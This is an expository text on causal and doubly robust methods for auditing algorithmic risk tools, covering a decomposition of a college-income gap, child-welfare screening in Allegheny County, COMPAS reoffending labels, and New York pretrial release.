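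$$\begin{aligned} E_a(Y)-E_b(Y) ={}& \underbrace{E_a(Y(0))-E_b(Y(0))}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{E_b(\tau)\,[E_a(D)-E_b(D)]}_{\text{prevalence}} \\ &+ \underbrace{E_a(D)\,[E_a(\tau)-E_b(\tau)]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_a(D,\tau)-\mathrm{Cov}_b(D,\tau)}_{\text{selection}}. \end{aligned}$$

The baseline component is the gap that would exist if nobody graduated. The prevalence component reflects different graduation rates, and the effect component reflects different average benefits from graduating. To illustrate selection, suppose half of each group graduates, and a degree would raise income by 20 points for half of each group and by nothing for the rest. If graduation is random in group $a$, that group gains 5 points on average. If only those who benefit graduate in group $b$, that group gains 10. Selection therefore narrows the gap by 5 points, even though graduation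 rates and average effects are the same in both groups.

Yu and Elwert estimated the components using orthogonal scores, machine learning and cross-fitting on data from 2,008 Americans who were teenagers in 1979. People from the poorer 40% of families ranked 21 percentiles lower in income than those from the richest 40% by their late thirties and early forties. In the richer group, 34% had graduated from college by age 29, compared with 9% in the poorer group.

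The baseline made up nearly 90% of the income gap, so most of the gap had nothing to do with college. Prevalence accounted for about 15%. Selection contributed about −7%, because poorer students were more likely to graduate if they stood to gain from it, while richer students were less likely to. The effect component was not significant. These estimates assume unconfoundedness for graduation but not for parental income. To reduce the prevalence component to zero, a hidden confounder would have to be about three times as strong as students' educational expectations, one of the strongest factors measured.

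How much college contributes to the gap also depends on what the analyst controls for. When Yu and Elwert compared only people with the same score on a test of academic achievement, the prevalence component fell from about 15% of the gap to between 3% and 6%. Most of that component came from the link between parental income and achievement before college.

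## Child welfare screening: error rates when decisions change outcomes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate most allegations of abuse. For other reports, which mainly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool's score, which runs from 1 to 20 and rates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate,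 which only a supervisor can override.

An auditor might want to know how often a score of this kind is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for Black families. Comparing old scores with what happened next can give misleading error rates. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the family then gets help that prevents the harm, the score counts as a false alarm even though the warning was correct.

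*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a school that offers tutoring to pupils who are likely to fail an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. To add invented numbers, suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and a model flags exactly those 80 pupils. Half of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass. Of the 80 boys who pass, the model had flagged 20, so its false positive rate for boys is 25%. It had flagged none of the 60 girls who pass, so its rate for girls is zero. This gap makes the model look unfair to boys, even though it correctly identified who needed help.

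Equal access to tutoring would not solve the problem. If girls attended too but the tutor's methods worked only for boys, the flagged boys would pass, the flagged girls would fail, and the same false gap would appear.

### Error rates under no investigation

Coston and colleagues propose defining errors by what would happen without the intervention. Let $D=1$ if the county investigates, and let $Y=1$ if someone reports the family again within six months, which is known as a re-referral. The potential outcome $Y(0)$ is whether a re-referral would occur without an investigation. The model gives each family a risk score $\hat s(X)$ and flags the family ($F=1$) if the score is above some threshold. The measures from the loan example then become:

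- True positive rate: $P(F=1 \mid Y(0)=1)$, the share flagged among families who would have a re-referral if nobody investigated.
- False positive rate: $P(F=1 \mid Y(0)=0)$, the share flagged among families who would not.
- Calibration: among families with scores close to $s$, the average of $Y(0)$ should be close to $s$.

Since $Y(0)$ is unknown for every family that the county investigated, the auditor replaces it with a value built from the doubly robust score:

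$$\phi = g(0,X) + \frac{(1-D)\,(Y-g(0,X))}{1-m(X)}.$$

Here $g(0,X)$ is the predicted risk of a re-referral without an investigation, and $m(X)$ is the probability of an investigation. The auditor fits both models on other families' data. They are separate from the model under audit, which could be a commercial product whose workings are secret. The estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}, \qquad \widehat{\text{FPR}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,(1-\phi_i)}{\sum_i (1-\phi_i)},$$

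and, for calibration, the average of $\phi_i$ among families whose scores fall in a given range. In the school example, every flagged pupil without a tutor failed, so $\phi$ is 1 for the tutored boys as well. The estimated false positive rate is then zero for both sexes.

A family with a predicted risk of 0.3 and a 0.6 probability of investigation contributes 0.3 if the county investigates, whatever happens afterwards. If the county doesn't investigate, the family contributes $0.3 + 0.7/0.4 = 2.05$ if a re-referral follows and $0.3 - 0.3/0.4 = -0.45$ if none does.

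No family can have a risk of 2.05 or −0.45, but the average across similar families is correct. Suppose there are 100 such families whose true risk without an investigation is 0.5, so the prediction of 0.3 is too low. The 60 investigated families contribute 0.3 each, or 18 in total. Of the other 40, the 20 with a re-referral contribute 41 in total and the 20 without one contribute −9. The sum is 50, which gives the true average of 0.5. The correction counts each uninvestigated family 2.5 times, as it did for households in the 401(k) example.

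Weak overlap makes the estimates unstable. If the probability of investigation is 0.99, an uninvestigated family with a re-referral contributes $0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3$. Among 1,000 families with that probability, only about ten are not investigated, and those ten determine the result. Even if the predicted risk of 0.3 is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average risk is about ±28 percentage points, compared with ±4.5 when the probability is 0.6. The county investigates the highest-scoring families by default, which will tend to weaken overlap for the families where errors matter most.

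Coston and colleagues suggest removing families whom the county is almost certain to investigate, since a risk score cannot help with a decision that is already clear. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) later analyzed the county's data in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* and removed the roughly 20% of calls with an estimated probability of investigation above 0.99. Their results changed little when they kept those calls. However, removing them means the audit no longer covers the most alarming calls.

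### Three ways to judge the same models

Coston and colleagues built two kinds of risk model. They trained the conventional model on the observed outcomes of all cases, including those where an intervention reduced the risk. They trained the counterfactual model only on cases without an intervention, so under unconfoundedness it estimates the risk if nobody intervenes. They then evaluated both models with the doubly robust estimators and two standard methods.

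One standard method compares predictions with the observed outcomes of all cases, which leads to the problem in the school example. The other uses only cases without an intervention. These cases show the outcomes the model is meant to predict, but they may be unrepresentative. For example, screeners are more likely to investigate a report about someone with a history of abuse, and that history also gives the model more information. Its accuracy on uninvestigated calls may therefore differ from its accuracy on investigated ones.

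An artificial data set of 100,000 cases allowed all three methods to be checked against the truth. It had two groups of about equal size with the same underlying risk. Treatment reduced everyone's risk by 90%, but it reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. Without treatment, 40% of all cases would have ended in harm, but only 17% did. The conventional model performed better on observed outcomes, although the counterfactual model was better on the true potential outcomes. Adding the treatment decision to the conventional model's inputs did not fix this shortcoming. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the result based on true potential outcomes, but the test was favourable because unconfoundedness held by design and the auditor's two models had the correct form.

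The real data came from more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 features per call. Coston and colleagues trained their own random forests to predict re-referral, so this was not a test of the county's tool. They could not use removal from home as the outcome because it happens only after an investigation, which leaves no data on $Y(0)$. The three evaluations led to three different conclusions:

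| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, all calls | The conventional model is better, and the counterfactual model overestimates risk |
| Observed outcomes, uninvestigated calls only | The two models are about equally good |
| Doubly robust, all calls | The counterfactual model is better, and the conventional model underestimates risk |

The choice of evaluation method also changed the conclusion about race. When evaluated against observed outcomes, the counterfactual model appeared calibrated differently for Black and White families. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the county investigating Black families more often, which lowered their observed re-referral rate. In the doubly robust evaluation, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both groups, while the conventional model underestimated risk for both. An auditor who relied on observed outcomes would have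 rejected the better model as unfair.

With real data, nobody can check the doubly robust result against the true $Y(0)$. Coston and colleagues therefore tested whether the models, trained only to predict re-referrals, could predict which investigated children the county would place outside their homes. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen placed child has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. The counterfactual model had an AUROC of 0.62. The conventional model had 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 expected from a score unrelated to placement. If the county had investigated only the half of calls with the highest conventional scores, it would have missed nearly half of the children it later placed. The half with the highest counterfactual scores would have included 73% of them.

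These results support the counterfactual model, but caseworkers and courts decide placement. If their decisions are biased, a model that predicts them well may reproduce the bias. Re-referral has a similar weakness because it depends on who reports a family. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse when the child is Black. A score can be perfectly calibrated for re-referral in both groups and still overstate the risk of maltreatment for Black children.

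### When equal observed rates imply equal risk

Many fairness methods try to equalise a measure based on observed outcomes. Coston and colleagues proved that this rarely equalises the same measure for potential outcomes. The simplest case concerns base rates, meaning how common the harm is in each group. For group $a$, let $r_a$ be the share who would suffer harm without an investigation, $p_a$ the share of those people whom the county investigates, and $q_a$ the share of the whole group who have an investigation and suffer harm anyway. The observed rate of harm is

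$$r_a(1-p_a) + q_a.$$

Suppose investigations always prevent harm, so $q$ is zero. In group $a$, 40% are at risk and the county investigates half of them. In group $b$, 25% are at risk and the county investigates a fifth of them. The observed rate of harm is 20% in both groups, even though the share at risk differs by 15 percentage points.

In general, if the observed rates are equal, the underlying risks are equal if and only if

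$$q_a - q_b = r_b\,(p_a - p_b),$$

provided that some at-risk people in each group escape investigation. The condition holds if the county investigates at-risk people at the same rate in both groups and the same share of each group suffers harm despite an investigation. Otherwise the two sides can match only by coincidence. Coston and colleagues proved similar results for predictive values (the share of flagged or unflagged people who suffer harm) and for error rates. These theorems hold even if unconfoundedness fails, because they concern the true quantities and not estimates of them.

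A model with equal observed error rates across groups can reduce the help that a disadvantaged group receives. Mishler and colleagues describe a school district that already gives tutors to 60% of the minority pupils who need one and 40% of the majority pupils who need one. In both groups, a model flags 80% of pupils who fail an exam and 10% of pupils who pass. Suppose tutoring always works, and the model flags pupils with the same exam result at the same rate whether or not they needed a tutor. Then 60% of the minority pupils in need pass because of their tutors and the other 40% fail, so the model flags $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 38\%$ of them, compared with 52% of majority pupils in need. If the district assigned tutors by the model's flags instead of its own judgement, the share of minority pupils in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

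Coston and colleagues also applied a standard fairness correction to their artificial data. The correction adjusts a model's scores until the observed error rates match across groups. The table shows the false negative rate for scores, which is the average of one minus the score among people who suffer harm.

| False negative rate | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
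| Observed outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Potential outcomes, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Potential outcomes, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The model was equally accurate for both groups before the correction. Afterwards, it underestimated risk more for the group that was already less likely to receive treatment. The size of this gap depends on how well the treatment works. It was only 0.01 when treatment reduced risk by 70% instead of 90%. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the Allegheny data, where error rates by race were already similar.

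### Repairing a model

A model satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if its true and false positive rates, defined by $Y(0)$, are the same in every group. Mishler and colleagues developed a way to bring an existing model close to this standard. Their method changes some of the model's flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and original flag. For group $a$, let $k_a$ be the probability that a flagged person keeps the flag and $u_a$ the probability that an unflagged person receives one. The new error rates are

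$$\text{FPR}_a^{\text{new}} = k_a\,\text{FPR}_a + u_a\,(1-\text{FPR}_a),$$

$$\text{FNR}_a^{\text{new}} = (1-k_a)(1-\text{FNR}_a) + (1-u_a)\,\text{FNR}_a,$$

where the false negative rate, FNR, is one minus the true positive rate. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in each error rate and how much weight to give to each kind of error. Because the formulas are linear in the unknown probabilities, a computer can find the best ones with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

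The auditor estimates the original error rates with $\phi$, as above. If the product of the errors in $g$ and $m$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$ or smaller, any amount by which the gap exceeds the chosen limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Mishler and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 5,278 people in Broward County, Florida. The potential outcome was whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if not detained before trial. With a limit of 5 percentage points on each gap, the method removed the high-risk label from 9% of the Black defendants who had it and gave it to 23% of the White defendants who did not.

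| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original | 43% | 24% |
| False positive rate, corrected | 39% | 42% |
| False negative rate, original | 30% | 53% |
| False negative rate, corrected | 36% | 41% |

The false positive rates became similar mainly because the corrected model made more mistakes about White defendants who would not have reoffended. The total error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The result is only an illustration, as Mishler and colleagues say. They adjusted for just sex, age, number of prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge, and they had to infer from jail dates whether a defendant had been detained.

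The method was less useful in Allegheny County. The researchers trained a new model whose error rates were already similar for Black and White families, and limited the gap in each rate to 1 percentage point. When they gave false negatives more than twice the weight of false positives, the method produced a model that flagged everybody. When they gave false positives more than 1.5 times the weight of false negatives, it flagged almost nobody. Both models satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, but neither helps a screener. The correction uses only a family's group and original flag, so it cannot pick out the riskier families among those with the same flag.

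Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, proposed a more flexible method that combines several models into one score. Let $b_i$ be the list of the models' predictions for person $i$ and $\beta$ the weights. The method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(\phi_i - \beta^\top b_i\big)^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big(\text{gap}_j(\beta)\big)^2,$$

where each gap is a disparity, such as the difference in false positive rates, and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty on it. The doubly robust value $\phi_i$ stands in for the unknown $Y(0)$, which is the connection to double machine learning. Since there is an explicit formula for the best weights, a user can compare many combinations of penalties quickly. Mishler and Kennedy trained and evaluated 1,331 combined models on simulated data in less than ten seconds. In these simulations, a penalty on the gap in false positive rates reduced it from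 0.10 to about 0.01, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.067 to 0.071. Unlike the random relabelling, the combined score is always the same for people with the same inputs.

On the COMPAS data, nearly all the combined models had smaller errors and smaller disparities than COMPAS itself. Much of this improvement did not come from the penalties, since an ordinary logistic regression on age and prior arrests had already reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.15 to 0.06, with a mean squared error of 0.22 against 0.24 for COMPAS. A model that gives everyone the same score has no disparities and an error of 0.26, so reducing disparities on these data lowers accuracy only slightly, partly because the models are not much more accurate than a constant score to begin with. A user who picks the best of 1,331 models should check it on fresh data, as Mishler and Kennedy did in a separate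 example predicting incomes.

### What call screeners know

All these estimates assume unconfoundedness. Coston and colleagues argue that this assumption may be reasonable in Allegheny County because the data include most of what screeners use. The file records the family's history, the type of allegation, and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. Those ratings may capture some information from the caller that the other variables miss.

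The auditor's records probably do not capture everything that screeners consider. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, and when they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. In Allegheny County, a technical fault once caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. Screeners therefore use information beyond the score, but this does not disprove unconfoundedness, since they may have found it in records that the auditor also has.

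If screeners use information that is missing from the file, the estimated risks are probably too low. Suppose 100 families look identical in the records, and screeners investigate the 60 whose callers sounded most worried. Without an investigation, 50% of those 60 would be re-referred, compared with 30% of the other 40. The auditor can observe the rate without an investigation only for those 40, and so applies 30% to everyone, although the true average is 42%. If screeners rely on such impressions more for one racial group than for the other, the error differs between groups and can create or hide a disparity.

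### Evaluations of the county's tool

Evaluations of the Allegheny tool have mostly measured how decisions changed after its introduction, not how accurate its scores would be if nobody investigated. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the first independent evaluation, carried out at Stanford, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if no re-referral followed within two months. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the racial gap in cases opened for services narrowed because the county opened more cases for White children, and that individual screeners did not become more consistent.

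Other researchers compared screeners' actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises their finding that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding them. In April 2022 county staff told the researchers that the county's analysts used a different data set and different rules for excluding cases. The team reran its analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), and the main findings did not change. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to make decisions alone.

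Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared the gap in investigation rates between Black and White families before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. This design assumes that without the tool, rates for the two groups would have followed parallel trends, and it does not require unconfoundedness. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children, and the gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with the highest scores, where the default applies, it fell by 6 points, or 65%. The overall gap partly reopened in later years, but the reduction for high scores lasted.

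The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. This estimate uses abuse reports as a comparison group because the county must investigate them with or without the tool. It is significant only at the 10% level.

The study also estimated the gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether they would enter foster care within six months if left at home. This is a potential outcome, like $Y(0)$. If the county had assigned calls to screeners at random, the researchers could have estimated it from differences between strict and lenient screeners. Assignment did not appear random, so they calculated a range instead. The gap was about 9 to 10 percentage points before the tool and 6 to 7 afterwards.

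Rittenhouse and colleagues measure errors using observed outcomes. Under one definition, a false positive is an investigation after which no child enters foster care within six months. This definition counts an investigation that prevented a removal as a mistake, as in the school example. The researchers acknowledge this and also count investigations that confirmed no allegation, which is a better measure because an investigation cannot prevent maltreatment that has already happened. As a share of all reports, investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for White children. False negatives, which are uninvestigated reports followed by a removal within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children. These figures only compare error rates before and after the tool was introduced,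 so other changes over the period could have contributed to the declines.

Two of the study's three authors have a stake in the tool because Vaithianathan led the team that the county chose to develop it and Putnam-Hornstein was a member (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The published results are still more modest than some of the county's own figures. The department's undated summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, states that the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports fell by 83%, compared with 65% in the 2026 article.

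A randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere avoids the assumption about trends. *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Investigations of Black children fell by 13 percentage points overall, but the estimate is imprecise. Black children made up only 4% of those in contact with the agency, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, compared with about half of the reports in Allegheny County.

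## Criminal courts: two ways to measure racial disparity

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending from the previous section, was nearly twice as likely to give a higher-risk label to Black defendants who did not reoffend as to White defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool treated both groups equally. The source code and training data of such products are usually unavailable, according to *TowerDebias* (2024), so outside auditors have to work from the tool's outputs and cannot settle the matter by deleting race and rerunning the software.

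Researchers have since developed two ways to analyse such a gap. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim trace it to causal paths, such as the path from race through criminal record to the risk label. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull measure the gap that remains among defendants who would behave the same way if a judge released them before trial.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) begins with a diagram of four kinds of variable. For COMPAS, $A$ is 1 for members of minority groups and 0 for the majority group, $Z$ is age and sex, $C$ is the criminal record and current charge, and $Y$ is 1 if the tool labels the defendant high risk. Arrows run from $A$, $Z$ and $C$ to $Y$, and from $A$ and $Z$ to $C$. A two-headed arrow between $A$ and $Z$ allows race to be associated with age and sex without causing them.

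Write $Y(a, C(a'))$ for the label a person would receive if their race were $a$ and their record were the one they would have had with race $a'$. The gap between the groups is then the sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned} E[Y \mid A=1]-E[Y \mid A=0] ={}& \underbrace{E[Y(1,C(0))-Y(0,C(0)) \mid A=0]}_{\text{direct}} \\ &+ \underbrace{E[Y(1,C(1))-Y(1,C(0)) \mid A=0]}_{\text{indirect}} \\ &+ \underbrace{E[Y(1,C(1)) \mid A=1]-E[Y(1,C(1)) \mid A=0]}_{\text{spurious}}. \end{aligned}$$

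The direct effect is the part of the disparity that does not run through the record or reflect differences in age and sex. The indirect effect runs through the record, which is a mediator. The spurious effect reflects differences in age and sex, and is "spurious" only in the sense that race does not cause it.

Suppose an invented tool labels 10% of older majority defendants with no record as high risk. It adds 20 percentage points for being young, 40 for having a record and 10 for belonging to a minority. In the majority group, 40% are young and 30% have a record, whatever their age. In the minority group, the figures are 60% and 50%. An auditor can move from one group's rate to the other's by changing one thing at a time:

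| Majority defendants | Labelled high risk |
|---|---|
| As they are | 30% |
| If the tool scored them as minority defendants | 40% |
| If they also had the records of minority defendants of the same age | 48% |
| If they also had the ages of minority defendants | 52% |

The gap of 22 points therefore consists of a direct effect of 10, an indirect effect of 8 and a spurious effect of 4. If the tool weighted records more heavily for one group than for the other, the direct and indirect effects would depend on the order of the steps, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the results from both orders.

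The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a racial disparity can be linked to American and European discrimination law. A direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment, in which the decision depends on race itself. Indirect and spurious effects are evidence of disparate impact, which a court may excuse if the variables behind them are necessary to the business.

The parts can also cancel out, so the gap can be zero even when they are not. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no overall gap almost never has all three parts at zero. They also applied three standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data. Each substantially reduced the gap, but none eliminated all the causal effects behind it.

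### The nested regression

The 30% and 52% in the table are plain averages, and the doubly robust score from the 401(k) study can estimate the 48%. The 40% is harder because it combines the tool's treatment of one group with the records of the other. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate it with two regressions, one nested inside the other:

1. A model $g(A,Z,C)$ learns to predict the label from race, age, sex and record.
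2. For each majority defendant, the computer calculates $g(1,Z,C)$, the predicted label for a minority defendant with the same age, sex and record.
3. A further model, fitted to majority defendants, predicts those values from age and sex alone. This gives $h(Z) = E[g(1,Z,C) \mid A=0, Z]$.

In the example, the tool labels 40% of young minority defendants without a record and 80% of those with one. Since 30% of young majority defendants have a record, $h$ is $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 80 = 52\%$ for young defendants. It is 32% for older defendants, and averaging $h$ over the majority group's ages gives 40%.

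The orthogonal score, which Plečko and Bareinboim take from a 2020 paper by Helmut Farbmacher and co-authors, corrects both regressions. For the average over all defendants it is

$$\begin{aligned} \psi ={}& h(Z) + \frac{1-A}{1-m(Z)}\big[g(1,Z,C)-h(Z)\big] \\ &+ \frac{A\,(1-m(Z,C))}{m(Z,C)\,(1-m(Z))}\big[Y-g(1,Z,C)\big] - \theta, \end{aligned}$$

where $m(Z)$ and $m(Z,C)$ are the probabilities of belonging to a minority, given age and sex alone or given the record as well. The first correction uses majority defendants to adjust $h$. The other uses minority defendants to adjust $g$, with the most weight on those whose records are typical of the majority. An older version of the score required the probability of every possible record, which is very hard to estimate when records contain many variables.

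Cross-fitting needs an extra split here because $h$ is trained to predict the predictions of $g$. If both models were fitted on the same people, the noise that $g$ had fitted would carry over into $h$. If each round leaves 4,000 defendants for training, the auditor could fit $g$ on 2,000 and $h$ on the other 2,000.

### What the COMPAS data show

Plečko and Bareinboim's *COMPAS Analysis* applies the method to ProPublica's data. It splits both the gap in actual reoffending and the gap in the tool's labels. The table gives gaps and effects in percentage points, with the reported margins of error. The rounded parts do not add up exactly to the gaps.

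| | Majority | Minority | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 39.4% | 48.0% | 8.6 | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
| Labelled high risk | 34.8% | 51.7% | 16.9 | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |
| Labelled high risk, among people who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 37.7% | 14.2 | 6.8 ± 2 | 5 ± 1.3 | 3 ± 2 |

The racial gap in labels is about twice the gap in reoffending. Race has a clear direct effect on the labels, but its direct effect on reoffending is not distinguishable from zero. The two direct effects differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 if we treat the estimates as independent, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe discriminated on the basis of race itself. They interpret the effect as that of perceived race because it is disputed whether race can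 be a cause.

Their conclusion goes further than the data allow. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, describes COMPAS as "supposedly 'race-blind'". If the software never receives a defendant's race, the direct effect must run through inputs that are associated with race but missing from ProPublica's file. The finding would then be that age, sex, criminal record and charge do not fully account for the gap in labels. That is still a reason to question the company, but it is weaker evidence of disparate treatment.

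The calculation is the same under each of these readings. With the steps in the order used above, the direct effect is $E[g(1,Z,C)-g(0,Z,C) \mid A=0]$. Apart from its sign, this is the unexplained part of a pay gap when women's pay is the reference. It is a causal effect only under the assumptions in the diagram.

The estimate for people who did not reoffend needs extra caution. Reoffending may be a collider, since both race and unrecorded circumstances may influence it. Detention may also have affected whether people reoffended.

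### Which arrows carry the result

The most important assumptions concern arrows that are missing from the diagram. Apart from the link between race and age or sex, it allows no hidden factor to influence two of the variables at once. Plečko and Bareinboim worked out what an auditor loses when each of these assumptions fails:

| Hidden common cause of | Parts that the data no longer determine |
|---|---|
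| Record and outcome | Direct and indirect |
| Age or sex, and outcome | All three |
| Age or sex, and record | All three |
| Race and record | All three |
| Race and outcome | All three |

In the first four cases, an auditor can sometimes recover the missing parts by replacing a group of variables, such as "the record", with a detailed diagram of its members. This does not help when race and the outcome share a hidden cause.

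In criminal justice, a hidden cause seems likely to affect both a person's criminal record and the outcome. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood gives its residents more past arrests and makes a new arrest more likely. If this is the only violated assumption, the estimate of 3 points for the spurious part still holds, but the split between direct and indirect effects does not. The same problem affects the labels if, for example, unstable employment leads to arrests and also raises the risk score.

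Some disputes about the diagram don't change the estimated direct effect. The association between race and age could reflect social history, or it could arise because the police arrest people of different ages in different racial groups. As long as selection into the data depends only on race, age and sex, the estimates are the same either way and only their interpretation changes. An auditor might also argue that age is a mediator. In the invented example, treating it as one would move 4 points from the spurious effect to the indirect effect and leave the direct effect at 10.

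### Learning from lenient judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, do not need a causal diagram. They study pretrial release in New York City, where a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether a defendant goes free until trial. Misconduct means failing to appear in court or being rearrested. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct after release, and let $T$ be 1 if an algorithm recommends release. The target parameter is the racial gap in recommendations among people with the same $Y(1)$, averaged over all defendants:

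$$\begin{aligned} \Delta ={}& (1-\bar\mu)\,\big[P_w(T=1 \mid Y(1)=0)-P_b(T=1 \mid Y(1)=0)\big] \\ &+ \bar\mu\,\big[P_w(T=1 \mid Y(1)=1)-P_b(T=1 \mid Y(1)=1)\big], \end{aligned}$$

where $w$ and $b$ stand for White and Black defendants and $\bar\mu$ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct.

Nobody knows $Y(1)$ for people who stayed in jail. But $\Delta$ depends only on averages, so the auditor doesn't need to know it for each person. For race $r$, let $t_r$ be the share whom the algorithm recommends releasing, $\mu_r$ the share who would commit misconduct, and $\rho_r$ the share to whom both apply. Then

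$$P_r(T=1 \mid Y(1)=1) = \frac{\rho_r}{\mu_r}, \qquad P_r(T=1 \mid Y(1)=0) = \frac{t_r-\rho_r}{1-\mu_r}.$$

The data show $t_r$ directly. That leaves four unknown numbers, $\mu$ and $\rho$ for each race.

New York's courts provide a way to estimate them because judges work in rotation. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of a judge is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be $\mu$. No judge does, but the pattern across judges suggests what would happen. In an invented city, it looks like this for one racial group:

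| Share of defendants whom the judge releases | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate among those released | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% |

A straight line through these points reaches 36% at a release rate of 100%, so $\mu$ is 0.36. This also gives the misconduct rate for people whom even the most lenient judge detained. The 90% of defendants whom that judge released account for $0.9 \times 32 = 28.8$ of the 36 percentage points. The remaining 7.2 must come from the detained 10%, so 72% of them would have committed misconduct if released.

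Without the line, random assignment only puts $\mu$ between 28.8%, if none of the detained 10% would have committed misconduct, and 38.8%, if all of them would have. Assuming a shape for the curve narrows this range to a single number. The assumption matters less when the most lenient judges release more defendants. In New York, some judges released 85% or more.

To find $\rho$, Arnold and colleagues repeat the extrapolation, this time using the share of each judge's released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They assume that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. A judge whose warnings made defendants more likely to return to court would violate this assumption. Unlike many studies of this kind, theirs does not assume that a lenient judge releases everyone whom a stricter judge would release.

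### The result in New York City

The data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, with 268 judges. Arnold and colleagues audited an algorithm they built themselves, not a tool that the city used. They trained boosted trees on released defendants, left out race, ethnicity and gender, and set the threshold to match the judges' overall release rate of 73%.

The algorithm recommended releasing White defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential (standard error 0.7). The unadjusted gap was 10.4 points. According to the abstract, the disparity at equal potential explains 77% of the unadjusted gap, though the rounded figures in the text give 76%. Two other extrapolations, straight-line and quadratic, gave 8.6 and 8.0 points, so the choice among the three curve shapes made little difference.

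The published estimates also show where the disparity arises. The last row of this table is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released ($\mu$) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release ($\rho$) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release recommendations among people who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
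| Release recommendations among people who would not | about 85% | about 83% |

Most of the disparity comes from greater leniency towards White defendants who would commit misconduct. At this release rate, the racial difference among defendants who would not commit misconduct is not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at wrongly detained people could therefore miss the disparity.

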